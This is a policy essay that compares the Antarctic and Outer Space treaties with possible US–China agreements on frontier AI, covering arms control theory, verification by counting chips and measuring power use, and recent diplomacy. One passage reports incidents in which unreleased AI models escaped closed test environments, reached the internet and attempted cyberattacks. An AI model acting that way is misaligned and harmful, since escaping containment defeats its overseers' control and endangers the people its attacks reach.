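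One objection is that space did get new rules. The Space Review's *Galactic governance* lists later agreements on rescuing astronauts, paying for damage and registering satellites, all in force by 1976. The superpowers wanted those rules, and a committee that could not make law itself was enough to produce them. SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came from talks between only two governments.

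Antarctic meetings have also failed to produce rules when governments did not want them. In 2005 the parties agreed on an annex setting out who should pay for environmental emergencies. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that the annex was still not in force because nine voting members, including the United States, China and India, had not approved it. Japan, another of the nine, had a bill before its parliament in May 2026.

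The Space Review's essay on vagueness explains the contrast differently, arguing that the space powers kept their treaty vague on purpose to protect their military and commercial freedom. On that view, regular meetings would have changed little, since either superpower could have blocked any rule it disliked.

This probably explains the gaps on weapons better than the lack of meetings does. It explains the minerals case less well, because Australia and France also had interests to protect yet helped write the replacement. The meetings gave them somewhere to negotiate a ban quickly, but did not make them want one.

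That advantage depends on governments submitting proposals. The Strategist counted the formal papers in which voting members propose decisions. Russia submitted three in 2024, two in 2025 and one in 2026, and China submitted one in 2024, one in 2025 and none in 2026. These numbers are small, and a drop may not last. The United States submitted none in 2025 but four in 2026.

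## Explaining why the rivals agreed

Negotiators, historians and political scientists have suggested at least eight reasons why the United States and the Soviet Union signed the two treaties. Several were true at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered. A cause is more likely to have mattered if it was present for both treaties and absent when the same governments failed to agree.

| Proposed cause | Antarctica, 1959 | Space, 1963–67 |
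|---|---|---|
| Low immediate value: neither superpower expected an important military advantage soon from what it gave up | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertain gains: neither could tell which of them would come out ahead in open competition | Partly | Yes |
| Early agreement: neither had yet deployed the weapons in question | Yes | Yes |
| Similar positions on claims: neither had claimed territory or recognized anyone else's claim | Yes | Yes |
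| Affordable detection: each could discover a serious breach without exposing many secrets of its own | Yes, by inspection | Yes, by watching from outside |
| Visible danger: a crisis had frightened both governments | No | Yes |
| Scientific networks: scientists from both countries already worked together | Yes | Weakly |
| Reputation: each expected other states to blame it for refusing | Yes | Yes |

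### What the two governments were giving up

The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* includes a May 1957 draft policy that describes Antarctica as having "little or no present economic value" but considerable scientific value. When the National Security Council discussed territorial claims that June, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained about what the policy would cost his department, according to the State Department's minutes.

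Officials were less sure about Antarctica's future value. A CIA paper from late 1958 mentions a report that the Soviet Union was interested in launching satellites from Antarctica, and a site that could launch satellites could probably launch missiles too. Low value alone therefore does not explain the treaty, since both governments would hardly have spent a year and a half negotiating over Antarctica if they had been certain it would never matter.

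Experts disagreed more openly about bombs in orbit. *The Province of All Mankind* describes a Rand Corporation study for Congress, which found that dropping a warhead straight down from orbit would take far too much propulsion, but that the amount needed became reasonable if the warhead descended over several thousand miles. The economist Thomas Schelling thought such weapons might make war less likely, because Khrushchev could be less confident that a surprise attack would succeed. American intelligence judged in 1962 that a Soviet orbital weapon would have minimal military effect in the near term and would compare badly with ordinary missiles until the end of the decade.

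The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency worried that the first deployment in space would start a contest of weapons and countermeasures. Neither government could predict who would be ahead after several rounds, so both had some reason not to start. There was less uncertainty in Antarctica. Admiral Burke was fairly confident that the United States had better title than the Soviet Union, and his opponents mostly doubted that a better title would make the Soviets leave.

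The timing helped because the weapons being banned did not yet exist. Nobody had to scrap anything, there were no crews or manufacturers to argue for keeping them, and a single example would be evidence of a breach. Some lawyers in the late 1950s pressed for early rules on space because governments had failed to control the atomic bomb when it was new. Others thought it was too soon, including Chester Ward, the US Navy's senior lawyer, who compared writing space law in 1957 to drafting a highway code without knowing how cars and trucks perform.

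Each group's argument holds for different rules. Diplomats could ban bombs in orbit without knowing much about future spacecraft, but they knew too little about lunar mining to write rules for it.

### Claims, scientists, crises and reputation

The superpowers' similar positions on territory explain the treaties' territorial clauses well. Each wanted free access without losing any rights, so the same wording suited both. These positions explain the weapons clauses less well, because two governments can agree that nobody owns a place and still both want missiles there.

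Scientific cooperation gave the Antarctic negotiators a list of countries to invite and a working example to follow. It contributed much less to the ban on bombs in orbit, which came from arms control officials and foreign ministries.

The Cuban missile crisis preceded the space agreement, but nothing like it preceded the Antarctic Treaty, so a crisis cannot have been necessary for agreement. In the space talks, the crisis explains Soviet behaviour better than American behaviour, because Kennedy had approved a separate ban before it began. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) gives another reason for the Soviet change, reporting that Gromyko made his public offer soon after the American official Raymond Garthoff made clear that Washington would not insist on inspection. Both explanations could be true, since the crisis could have made Moscow want an agreement and Garthoff's assurance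 could have made this one acceptable.

Reputation mattered in both cases, but its influence was limited. When the United States resumed atmospheric nuclear tests in April 1962, three thousand people protested in Tokyo, and police arrested more than 300 demonstrators at the American embassy in London. The United States still carried out the Starfish Prime high-altitude test that July and more high-altitude tests in the autumn. Reputation probably had more effect once a government had made a public promise. In Resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), the UN General Assembly welcomed both superpowers' stated intention to keep nuclear weapons out of space, so either would have broken its own word as well as the resolution by putting them there.

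Cameron (2020) argues instead, in *What History Can Teach*, that the superpowers used Cold War arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. This explanation fits the secret drafting of the 1963 space declaration and the American wish to keep Beijing out of Antarctica. It fits the final treaties less well, because the Antarctic Treaty gave seven smaller claimants a veto and the Outer Space Treaty let China join.

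The two governments could also sign for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements that states seek for disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that policymakers have often pursued several of these aims together. In 1963 Washington wanted to avoid a new arms race, but also to protect its spy satellites and stop a Soviet orbital bomb.

### Coe and Vaynman on inspection and secrets

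Two rivals could often both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal secrets that a rival could use against the inspected government. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who could show that the programmes had ended could also have learned how to overthrow him.

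Coe and Vaynman set this out as a game between a state A, which watches, and a state B, which may secretly arm. A deal without inspectors is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

- **λ** is the chance that B's secret effort produces the weapon in one period.
- **τ** is the chance that A detects the effort if it has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is what the two states save between them by having a deal.
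- **W** is what B can expect once it has the weapon, and **V** is what it can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses.
- **k** is the cost of the effort.
- **δ**, slightly less than 1, is how much a state values the next period compared with this one.

The left side is the most that B could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. A finds out if it detects the effort or the weapon appears. The right side is what B expects to gain. Better intelligence raises τ and makes a deal easier, while a more decisive weapon raises W and makes a deal harder.

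If spies and satellites cannot make τ high enough, B can admit inspectors. But inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a war. B has to be open enough that it would not gain by cheating, but not so open that A would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. But Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection reveals nothing else of military use, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

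Their evidence includes the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Spies and newspapers could count battleships, so the naval powers limited them without inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, and Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1980s the superpowers agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles after the United States worked out a narrower kind of inspection, which included a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

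The theory correctly predicts how states would check compliance with each part of the Antarctic and space treaties. The treaties allowed inspectors in Antarctica and on the Moon, where they would see few secrets, but not at launch pads, where they would have seen spy satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union could instead watch orbit from a distance.

Coe and Vaynman do not explain why the two governments wanted the bans. They assume that one rival would arm without a deal, and set aside the case where it would not, since no deal would then be needed. Sceptics say that the second case describes both Antarctica and space.

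### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, applied the same reasoning to technologies that have both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. States need closer inspection when the uses look alike, but close inspection exposes more when the technology is widely used.

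| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Best prospects: satellites before 1970, long-range missiles after it | Possible with limited inspection or none: warships |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Possible with close inspection: nuclear technology | Worst prospects: satellites after 1970, drones |

They sorted 24 technologies in this way and found only one arms control agreement among those with the worst prospects. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

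By their account, the Outer Space Treaty came at a good moment. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialized jobs, and American intelligence was fairly good at working out what each Soviet one was for. But Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defence, told senators in 1967 that the Soviet Union could put a few weapons in orbit without the Americans knowing. The Americans could therefore tell satellites apart well enough to verify a ban on a large orbiting force, but not a ban on every bomb.

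Antarctica is harder to place in the table, because the treaty restricted what states could do in one region rather than a technology. Ships, aircraft and tractors had many uses, but their factories and fleets were thousands of miles away, so an inspector at a polar station learned little beyond the station itself. Vaynman and Volpe found a milder version of this in the Korean armistice of 1953 and the peace between Egypt and Israel, which confined inspectors to certain ports or zones.

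### An illustrative rule

The following rule is only an illustration and comes from none of these authors. A state prefers a ban if

G > F + I + (p × L)

G is what a state gains from its rival's restraint, F is the value of the option it gives up, and I is the harm to its security from letting the rival inspect. The chance that the rival cheats without being caught is p, and L is the state's loss if that happens.

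Suppose a government is considering a ban on bombs in orbit and can choose whether to include inspections at launch sites. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | No inspection | Inspection of every launch |
|---|---|---|
| G, gain from the rival's restraint | 30 | 30 |
| F, own forgone option | 10 | 10 |
| I, secrets exposed | 0 | 20 |
| p × L, risk from cheating | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 |
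| Total cost | 22 | 32 |
| Prefers the ban? | Yes | No |

Inspection makes cheating much less likely here, but the secrets it exposes would hurt the government more than the lower risk would help it. The government would therefore sign the weaker agreement and refuse the stronger one, as the United States did with the orbital ban. The rival has to make the same comparison, and a ban is possible only if both governments decide it is worth signing.

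Real governments do not know these numbers, and their officials argue about them. The rule also treats p as fixed, but in Coe and Vaynman's model a rival that expects to be caught does not cheat.

### Four other negotiations

In 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with the uranium mines. No country could have used a veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would have given up its atomic bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first.

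The Baruch Plan failed, although everyone had seen the danger at Hiroshima and both governments cared about how they looked to others. The United States already had the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was working hard to get one. Inspectors would also have needed access to mines and factories across the Soviet Union, which was very secretive.

The shortest route for bombers and missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union ran over the Arctic. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons on the islands of Novaya Zemlya, and the United States had an air base in Greenland and radar stations across the far north. On 2 May 1958, the day the United States issued invitations to the Antarctic conference, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution supporting an Arctic inspection zone to guard against surprise attack. The two governments were failing to agree on the Arctic while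 moving toward agreement on Antarctica, so a general thaw in relations can't explain the Antarctic Treaty.

A 1920 treaty does limit military use of one part of the Arctic by barring naval bases and fortifications from Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands. The Soviet Union joined the treaty in 1935, before any country had missiles that could fly over the pole.

The superpowers held talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79. By then the Soviet Union had been testing an interceptor for a decade. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the American space shuttle to count as an anti-satellite weapon, because a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Americans refused, and suspected that Soviet satellites had hidden capabilities of their own. Two more attempts failed in the 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to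 check a ban could reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe attribute these failures mainly to the technology. That explains a good part of them, but anti-satellite weapons had also become more valuable because armed forces now relied on satellites.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. The Soviet Union had proposed banning all military uses of the seabed, but the United States wanted to keep the underwater microphones it used to detect Soviet submarines. The final treaty did not cover the microphones or the submarines. Crises and joint research programmes did little to bring the treaty about, which suggests that neither was essential to this kind of agreement.

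| Case | Low value to both | Not yet deployed | Affordable detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, 1959 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–67 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Treaty |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Treaty |
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | No | No | No | No agreement |
| The Arctic, 1958 | No | No | No | No agreement |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–79 | No | No | No | No agreement |

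### Did they ban only what they did not want?

Sceptics have argued since the treaties were new that the rivals gave up little by signing them. The *Chicago Tribune* remarked that there were no "wars of liberation" brewing on Jupiter, according to *The Province of All Mankind*. The historian Walter McDougall called the Outer Space Treaty "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping space free of weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences writes, more gently, that the treaty closed off "unattractive avenues for military competition".

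The American records partly support them. According to a State Department note, when officials discussed whether to keep the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit, Paul Nitze of the Defense Department said nobody had a clear idea why they needed that option. In 1967 General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, assured senators that the treaty would not stop American military work in space and would probably lead to more of it.

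But some powerful people did want what the treaties prohibited. The Joint Chiefs opposed the Antarctic policy of 1958 and wanted to claim territory instead, and the United States gave up peaceful nuclear explosions in Antarctica only when its refusal threatened the conference. Soviet engineers were already designing an orbital missile when Gromyko offered the ban in 1963.

The objection also assumes that a state's desire for a weapon is fixed. A promise is useful when each side would build a weapon only because it feared the other might. Gilpatric had said much the same about American bombs in orbit. In the illustrative rule, F can be close to zero while G is still large.

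A narrower version of the objection still holds. Neither treaty made either superpower give up a weapon it already relied on. The nuclear explosions were an engineering idea that nobody had tried in Antarctica, and the Chiefs lost an argument about land the United States had never claimed.

### What two successes can prove

The two treaties show that hostile governments can make and keep a limited agreement without trusting each other or settling their other disputes. The rivals did not need a crisis to agree on the Antarctic Treaty, or inspectors for the orbital ban.

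The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because people remember them for having succeeded. They are also not independent cases, since the same two superpowers led both negotiations within eight years and the drafters of the later treaty copied from the earlier one. With only two cases, anything they share can look like a cause of the agreements, even if it is a coincidence.

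The four additional cases only partly help show which conditions mattered, because low value, early timing and practical detection were all present in the successes and all missing in the failures. The naval treaties that Coe and Vaynman describe are more useful. The naval powers valued their battleships highly and already had many, yet they accepted limits because everyone could count the ships. Rivals can therefore sometimes limit an important weapon they already have, provided that each can see what the other is doing.

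## Judging whether the same conditions hold for AI

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave alone things that neither relied on. The United States and China already rely on AI, so a treaty restricting all of it would have little chance. A narrower treaty could limit the training of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or ban one military use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Governments could also agree to exchange information about safety without restricting anything.

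### What each government would give up

In 1948 the American Joint Chiefs saw little strategic value in Antarctica. By contrast, a former State Department arms control official, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls today's AI models the most powerful hacking weapons ever created and thinks their capability doubles every four months. They are also commercial products that hundreds of millions of people use, so a limit on training could reduce a country's economic growth as well as its military power.

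A ban on AI control of nuclear launches would require countries to give up much less. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). According to Brookings, an American think tank, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already wanted the restraint for its own reasons. Similarly, the Pentagon had told the air force to leave orbital bombs out of its plans years before Kennedy approved a ban on them.

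The superpowers also agreed before either had put a bomb in orbit. It is too late to agree on rules before today's AI models exist, but not before much stronger ones are built. The difficulty is deciding where to set the limit. According to an essay in Lawfare, AI has no clear end point like the space race's flag on the Moon. Negotiators would have to pick a point on a continuous scale of capability, and staff and investors at companies just below it would press to raise it.

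Waiting to set rules for AI can make it harder to control. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) recalls David Collingridge's dilemma, that a new technology is easy to control while its harms are unclear but hard to control once they are obvious.

Military and civilian uses of AI are also hard to separate. A model that finds a software flaw for the owner to fix can find the same flaw for an attacker. By Vaynman and Volpe's test, AI is among the technologies with the worst prospects for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and much of the economy depends on it. Using AI to control nuclear launches is an exception, since it has no civilian use.

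### Who is ahead, and who could defect

Neither superpower could predict who would win a weapons contest in orbit. In AI, both governments can see that American companies are ahead, but neither can tell how long the lead will last. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028. Only two months earlier, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts had told a state-run newspaper that Americans were anxious because China was closing the gap.

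A lead of a few months is hard to keep because others can reproduce what the leader has done. China Books Review's *Before parity* reports that the founder of Anthropic, an American AI company, expected Chinese and open-source developers to match its Mythos model within six to twelve months. If a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough computers can run the model. A treaty between two governments could not recall those copies. The countries that negotiated the 1967 Outer Space Treaty did not face this problem, because satellites could not be copied and shared like files.

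Private companies also make defection easier. Chesterman reports that industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked in 2022, and thinks the divide between public and private power may matter more than the one between East and West. Kennedy could keep American bombs out of orbit by giving orders to his own armed forces, but a president who agreed to limit AI would have to make companies comply. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between states, slowed only by financial and physical limits.

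The companies sometimes want to go slower than governments do. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slower pace, while the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves. The Outer Space Treaty also offers a legal model, since it makes governments responsible for what their companies do. This model would work for AI only if governments supervised the companies, but Chesterman finds that most governments outside the European Union have been wary of new laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage.

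### Fear of AI and fear of losing

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) links the companies' calls to several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from closed test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, has named "weaponization and runaway AI" as the two main risks. China has published a framework for frontier risks, and according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the major powers are starting to agree about the worst dangers. In an October poll quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

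Two governments can fear the same AI accident and still be more afraid of falling behind each other. Bessent has also said that staying ahead of China is important. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an AI slowdown, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

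The Cold War precedent can put Chinese officials off. The Townhall article recounts a meeting in Beijing where its writer mentioned Soviet-American nuclear coordination and a counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Harding's case for the space precedent

Verity Harding, then at Google's AI company DeepMind, proposed the Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI. *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020) starts from the claim that rivals can agree even in very dangerous times. The American and Soviet governments did agree on Antarctica and outer space, but they failed to agree on atomic bombs, the Arctic and anti-satellite weapons, so their hostility did not decide the outcome.

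She then argues that AI resembles space in the 1960s because both involve a huge potential advance, uncertainty about when it will come, and widespread fears. This is the weakest part of her case. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms, unlike the rockets of the 1960s, are already everywhere in business. Harding concedes that the treaty's drafters foresaw neither cheap technology nor private space companies, and AI already has low-cost copies and powerful companies. She goes slightly too far in writing that the treaty does not account for companies, since Article VI covers them.

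Her third premise is that an early, limited treaty is better than none, and that its limits were "a feature and not a flaw". The orbital ban is good evidence for this, because the superpowers agreed on it only after they stopped insisting on broader disarmament. Khan objects that any fixed set of rules will be partly wrong or go out of date, and wants a body that can change them. The two treaties support him on minerals, since countries used regular Antarctic meetings to replace a failed agreement within three years.

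Finally, Harding credits political leaders who looked beyond national success, and says Kennedy's goal of reaching the Moon spurred governments to make policy. But Kennedy also wanted to protect American spy satellites, so national interest was much of the motive. Chesterman notes that Harding's later book, *AI Needs You*, deals largely with the United States and Britain and often addresses Western democracies. That leaves out the Chinese government, whose participation any agreement on frontier AI would need.

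The precedent is still useful as a source of methods. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works comparing AI with nuclear technology and found that such comparisons can help even when the technologies differ, for instance by showing what would not work.

### Is mutual restraint rational?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both Washington and Beijing. Whether that is true depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the government making the choice.

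| Its choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if a lone winner might lose control of its AI | 2 | 1 |

If winning alone is safe, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If winning alone is dangerous, restraint is better as long as the rival also restrains itself. If the rival does so with probability q, restraint is the better choice when 3q > 2q + (1 − q), which means q must be more than one half.

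The argument for mutual restraint therefore depends on the premise that winning alone is worth less than it seems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel et al., 2026), summarized in *The Selfish Moratorium*, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) reject the premise and argue that continued American leadership is the key to safety. A common warning that a pause would give China a huge advantage applies to a pause by the United States alone, so it does not rebut Martin and Kelly.

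The second premise is that each government can be confident that the other will cooperate. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt, in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both outcomes are stable, so hunters who doubt each other settle for rabbits. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The former arms control official doubts that China would make or keep robust commitments.

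The size of the American lead also affects whether the United States has reason to cooperate with China. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. They argue that a runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but that two runners who both begin at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

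They also consider a race with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the last. If AI that is 5 per cent better brings a 5 per cent gain, AI that is 10 per cent better might bring a 20 per cent gain. The first steps away from a tie are then worth least, so evenly matched rivals still have little reason to race. But the argument weakens as a lead grows. If China really is falling nine months behind, Washington has less reason to accept a truce than it did in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have caught up.

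### China and second place

In their October 2026 article, Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently second. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI, and to use the threat to get a deal binding both countries.

Their first premise has strong historical support. Britain refused a standstill on Antarctic posts in 1948 because it might have legitimized its rivals' existing posts. One scholar whose work Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance. China's response to Amodei's essay was similar. However, a weaker country might temporarily accept second place if it expected to fall further behind without a deal.

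The next premise is that the United States has something to threaten China with. The delays at Tencent and Alibaba suggest that American chip controls hurt Chinese companies. But the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, and Brookings reports that none had been sold by mid-May 2026 because Beijing objected. Chip controls are a weaker threat if China is willing to go without American chips.

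Pressure also might not produce an agreement. American attempts to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica made it more determined to get in. Throttling would also widen the gap that China objects to, so it might be more useful as a threat than as a policy. A shared ceiling on capability would be easier for China to accept than a freeze, because a ceiling would let China catch up. But the United States would have to give up part of its lead.

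### What inspectors could check

Antarctic inspectors visited stations thousands of miles from a rival's factories. Governments have no similar empty territory where they could ban AI, and software can run in any country. The best counterargument is that training the strongest models takes large numbers of scarce chips in big data centres, which Goldstein and Salib expect to be easy to spot.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) admits that nobody understands the dangers well enough to ban "dangerous AI" directly, so it proposes checking for large training runs instead. Inspectors would first exclude hardware too weak for such a run, including personal computers, and then check how operators used the rest.

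A rough calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations, an illustrative figure. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40 per cent of that in practice.

| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 years | 0.15 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 15 megawatts |
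| 100,000 | 29 days | 150 megawatts |

The largest cluster would use as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes, so satellites and power records would probably reveal it. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to a tenth, 10,000 chips could train it in 29 days, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by looking at the building. When many chips train a model together, they must exchange data constantly, but small groups of chips can run a finished model separately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors monitor chip use on site and could restrict the links between chips, to hinder training while still allowing existing models to run. If inspectors could not be sure how chips were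 being used, operators would have to switch them off. That would be very expensive if verification methods were not ready.

| What to verify | What governments could do now | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track sales by the few manufacturers and count chips at declared sites | Smuggled chips and older, unrecorded stock |
| Data centres | Use satellite images, power records and visits | Small or well-hidden sites |
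| Training runs | Compare declared work with power use, network traffic and operators' records | Runs split between sites, and training that resembles ordinary use |
| Finished models | Test the models that developers provide | Copies, later changes and secret military uses |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI. Combining several methods should make cheating harder, but most of these checks need the other government's cooperation, which it can withdraw. Russia, for example, stopped nuclear inspections under the New START treaty in 2022 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

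Inspections could also expose secrets, the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control generally. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might reveal companies' proprietary information. Wasil and colleagues blame the convention's lack of verification for the failure to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed. Inspectors checking AI development would enter buildings where companies keep their most valuable models. Governments could monitor the power supply and network from outside the machines, but they would learn less about the work the machines were doing.

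### Three agreements compared

An exchange of safety information would require less of the two governments than the other possible agreements. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, argues that the United States can benefit from safety cooperation without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a university security institute in Beijing, similarly proposes managing risks separately from competition over capabilities.

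Even this could go wrong, because a detailed report on how a model escaped its controls might help a rival build a better model or attack the original. One study in Hatz's review found that cooperating on complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Basic warnings and test results would be easier to share.

Either government could hide a breach of a ban on AI control of nuclear launches, because neither would let the other inspect its launch software. But neither seems to want to break the ban, and that matters more here than the chance of getting caught.

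| Condition | Limit on frontier training | Ban on AI control of nuclear launches | Shared safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low present value | **Unmet:** AI brings both governments wealth and military power. | **Met:** both leaders already wanted a human in control. | **Met:** neither country has to stop any work. |
| Uncertainty over who leads | **Partly met:** the United States leads, but perhaps not for long. | **Met:** neither can be sure of gaining from automated launches. | **Partly met:** the leader may have more to teach than to learn. |
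| Agreement before deployment | **Partly met:** strong models are on sale, but much stronger ones do not exist yet. | **Met:** neither government has announced such a system. | **Partly met:** warnings can still come before the next generation of models. |
| Separate civilian and military uses | **Unmet:** one training run can serve both. | **Met:** nuclear launch has no civilian use. | **Partly met:** safety findings can also help attackers. |
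| Detectability | **Partly met:** large sites are visible, but their work is harder to identify. | **Unmet:** outsiders cannot inspect launch software. | **Partly met:** each can test what it receives, but not see what the other withholds. |
| Visible shared danger | **Partly met:** both worry about losing control, but also about losing the race. | **Met:** both leaders publicly accepted the danger in 2024. | **Met:** both would want early warning of a serious incident. |
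| Few actors able to defect | **Partly met:** few can train frontier models, but many can copy them. | **Partly met:** other nuclear states would remain outside a two-country ban. | **Partly met:** companies hold much of the information and could keep it back. |

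## Which of these steps governments can take on AI

The United States and China have started with the least demanding agreement. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither has accepted any limit on what its companies may build.

### Joint science without a joint programme

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members serve as individuals, review existing research and report once a year, and their mandate excludes military uses. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly reviews research on AI risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that a British government institute published that report in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries.

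The scientists of the International Geophysical Year made new measurements using common methods and shared the results. The two AI bodies mostly summarize other people's published work, and companies keep much of the research on their strongest models private. The United States also voted against the list of panel members in February 2026.

A closer equivalent would be for American and Chinese testers to run the same tests on their own countries' models and exchange the results. But the tests are poor. According to Scholefield and colleagues, small changes in the wording of a question can significantly change a model's score, and the British institute says that tests cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the argument that a model that fails hard biology questions is probably little use to someone making a biological weapon, but that a model that answers them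 may not be much use either. Shared tests could therefore rule out some dangers more easily than they could prove that a danger exists.

Governments might also hide bad results. In 1955 the scientists in Paris agreed that their research would have no bearing on territorial claims. Testers may need a similar promise that a worrying score will not become a reason for new trade restrictions.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

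An agreement to slow frontier AI would achieve little unless both the United States and China joined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The United States and China were slow to confirm their talks on AI. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue but gave no date. The United States had made no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared.

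President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's official list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published much the same terms but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count.

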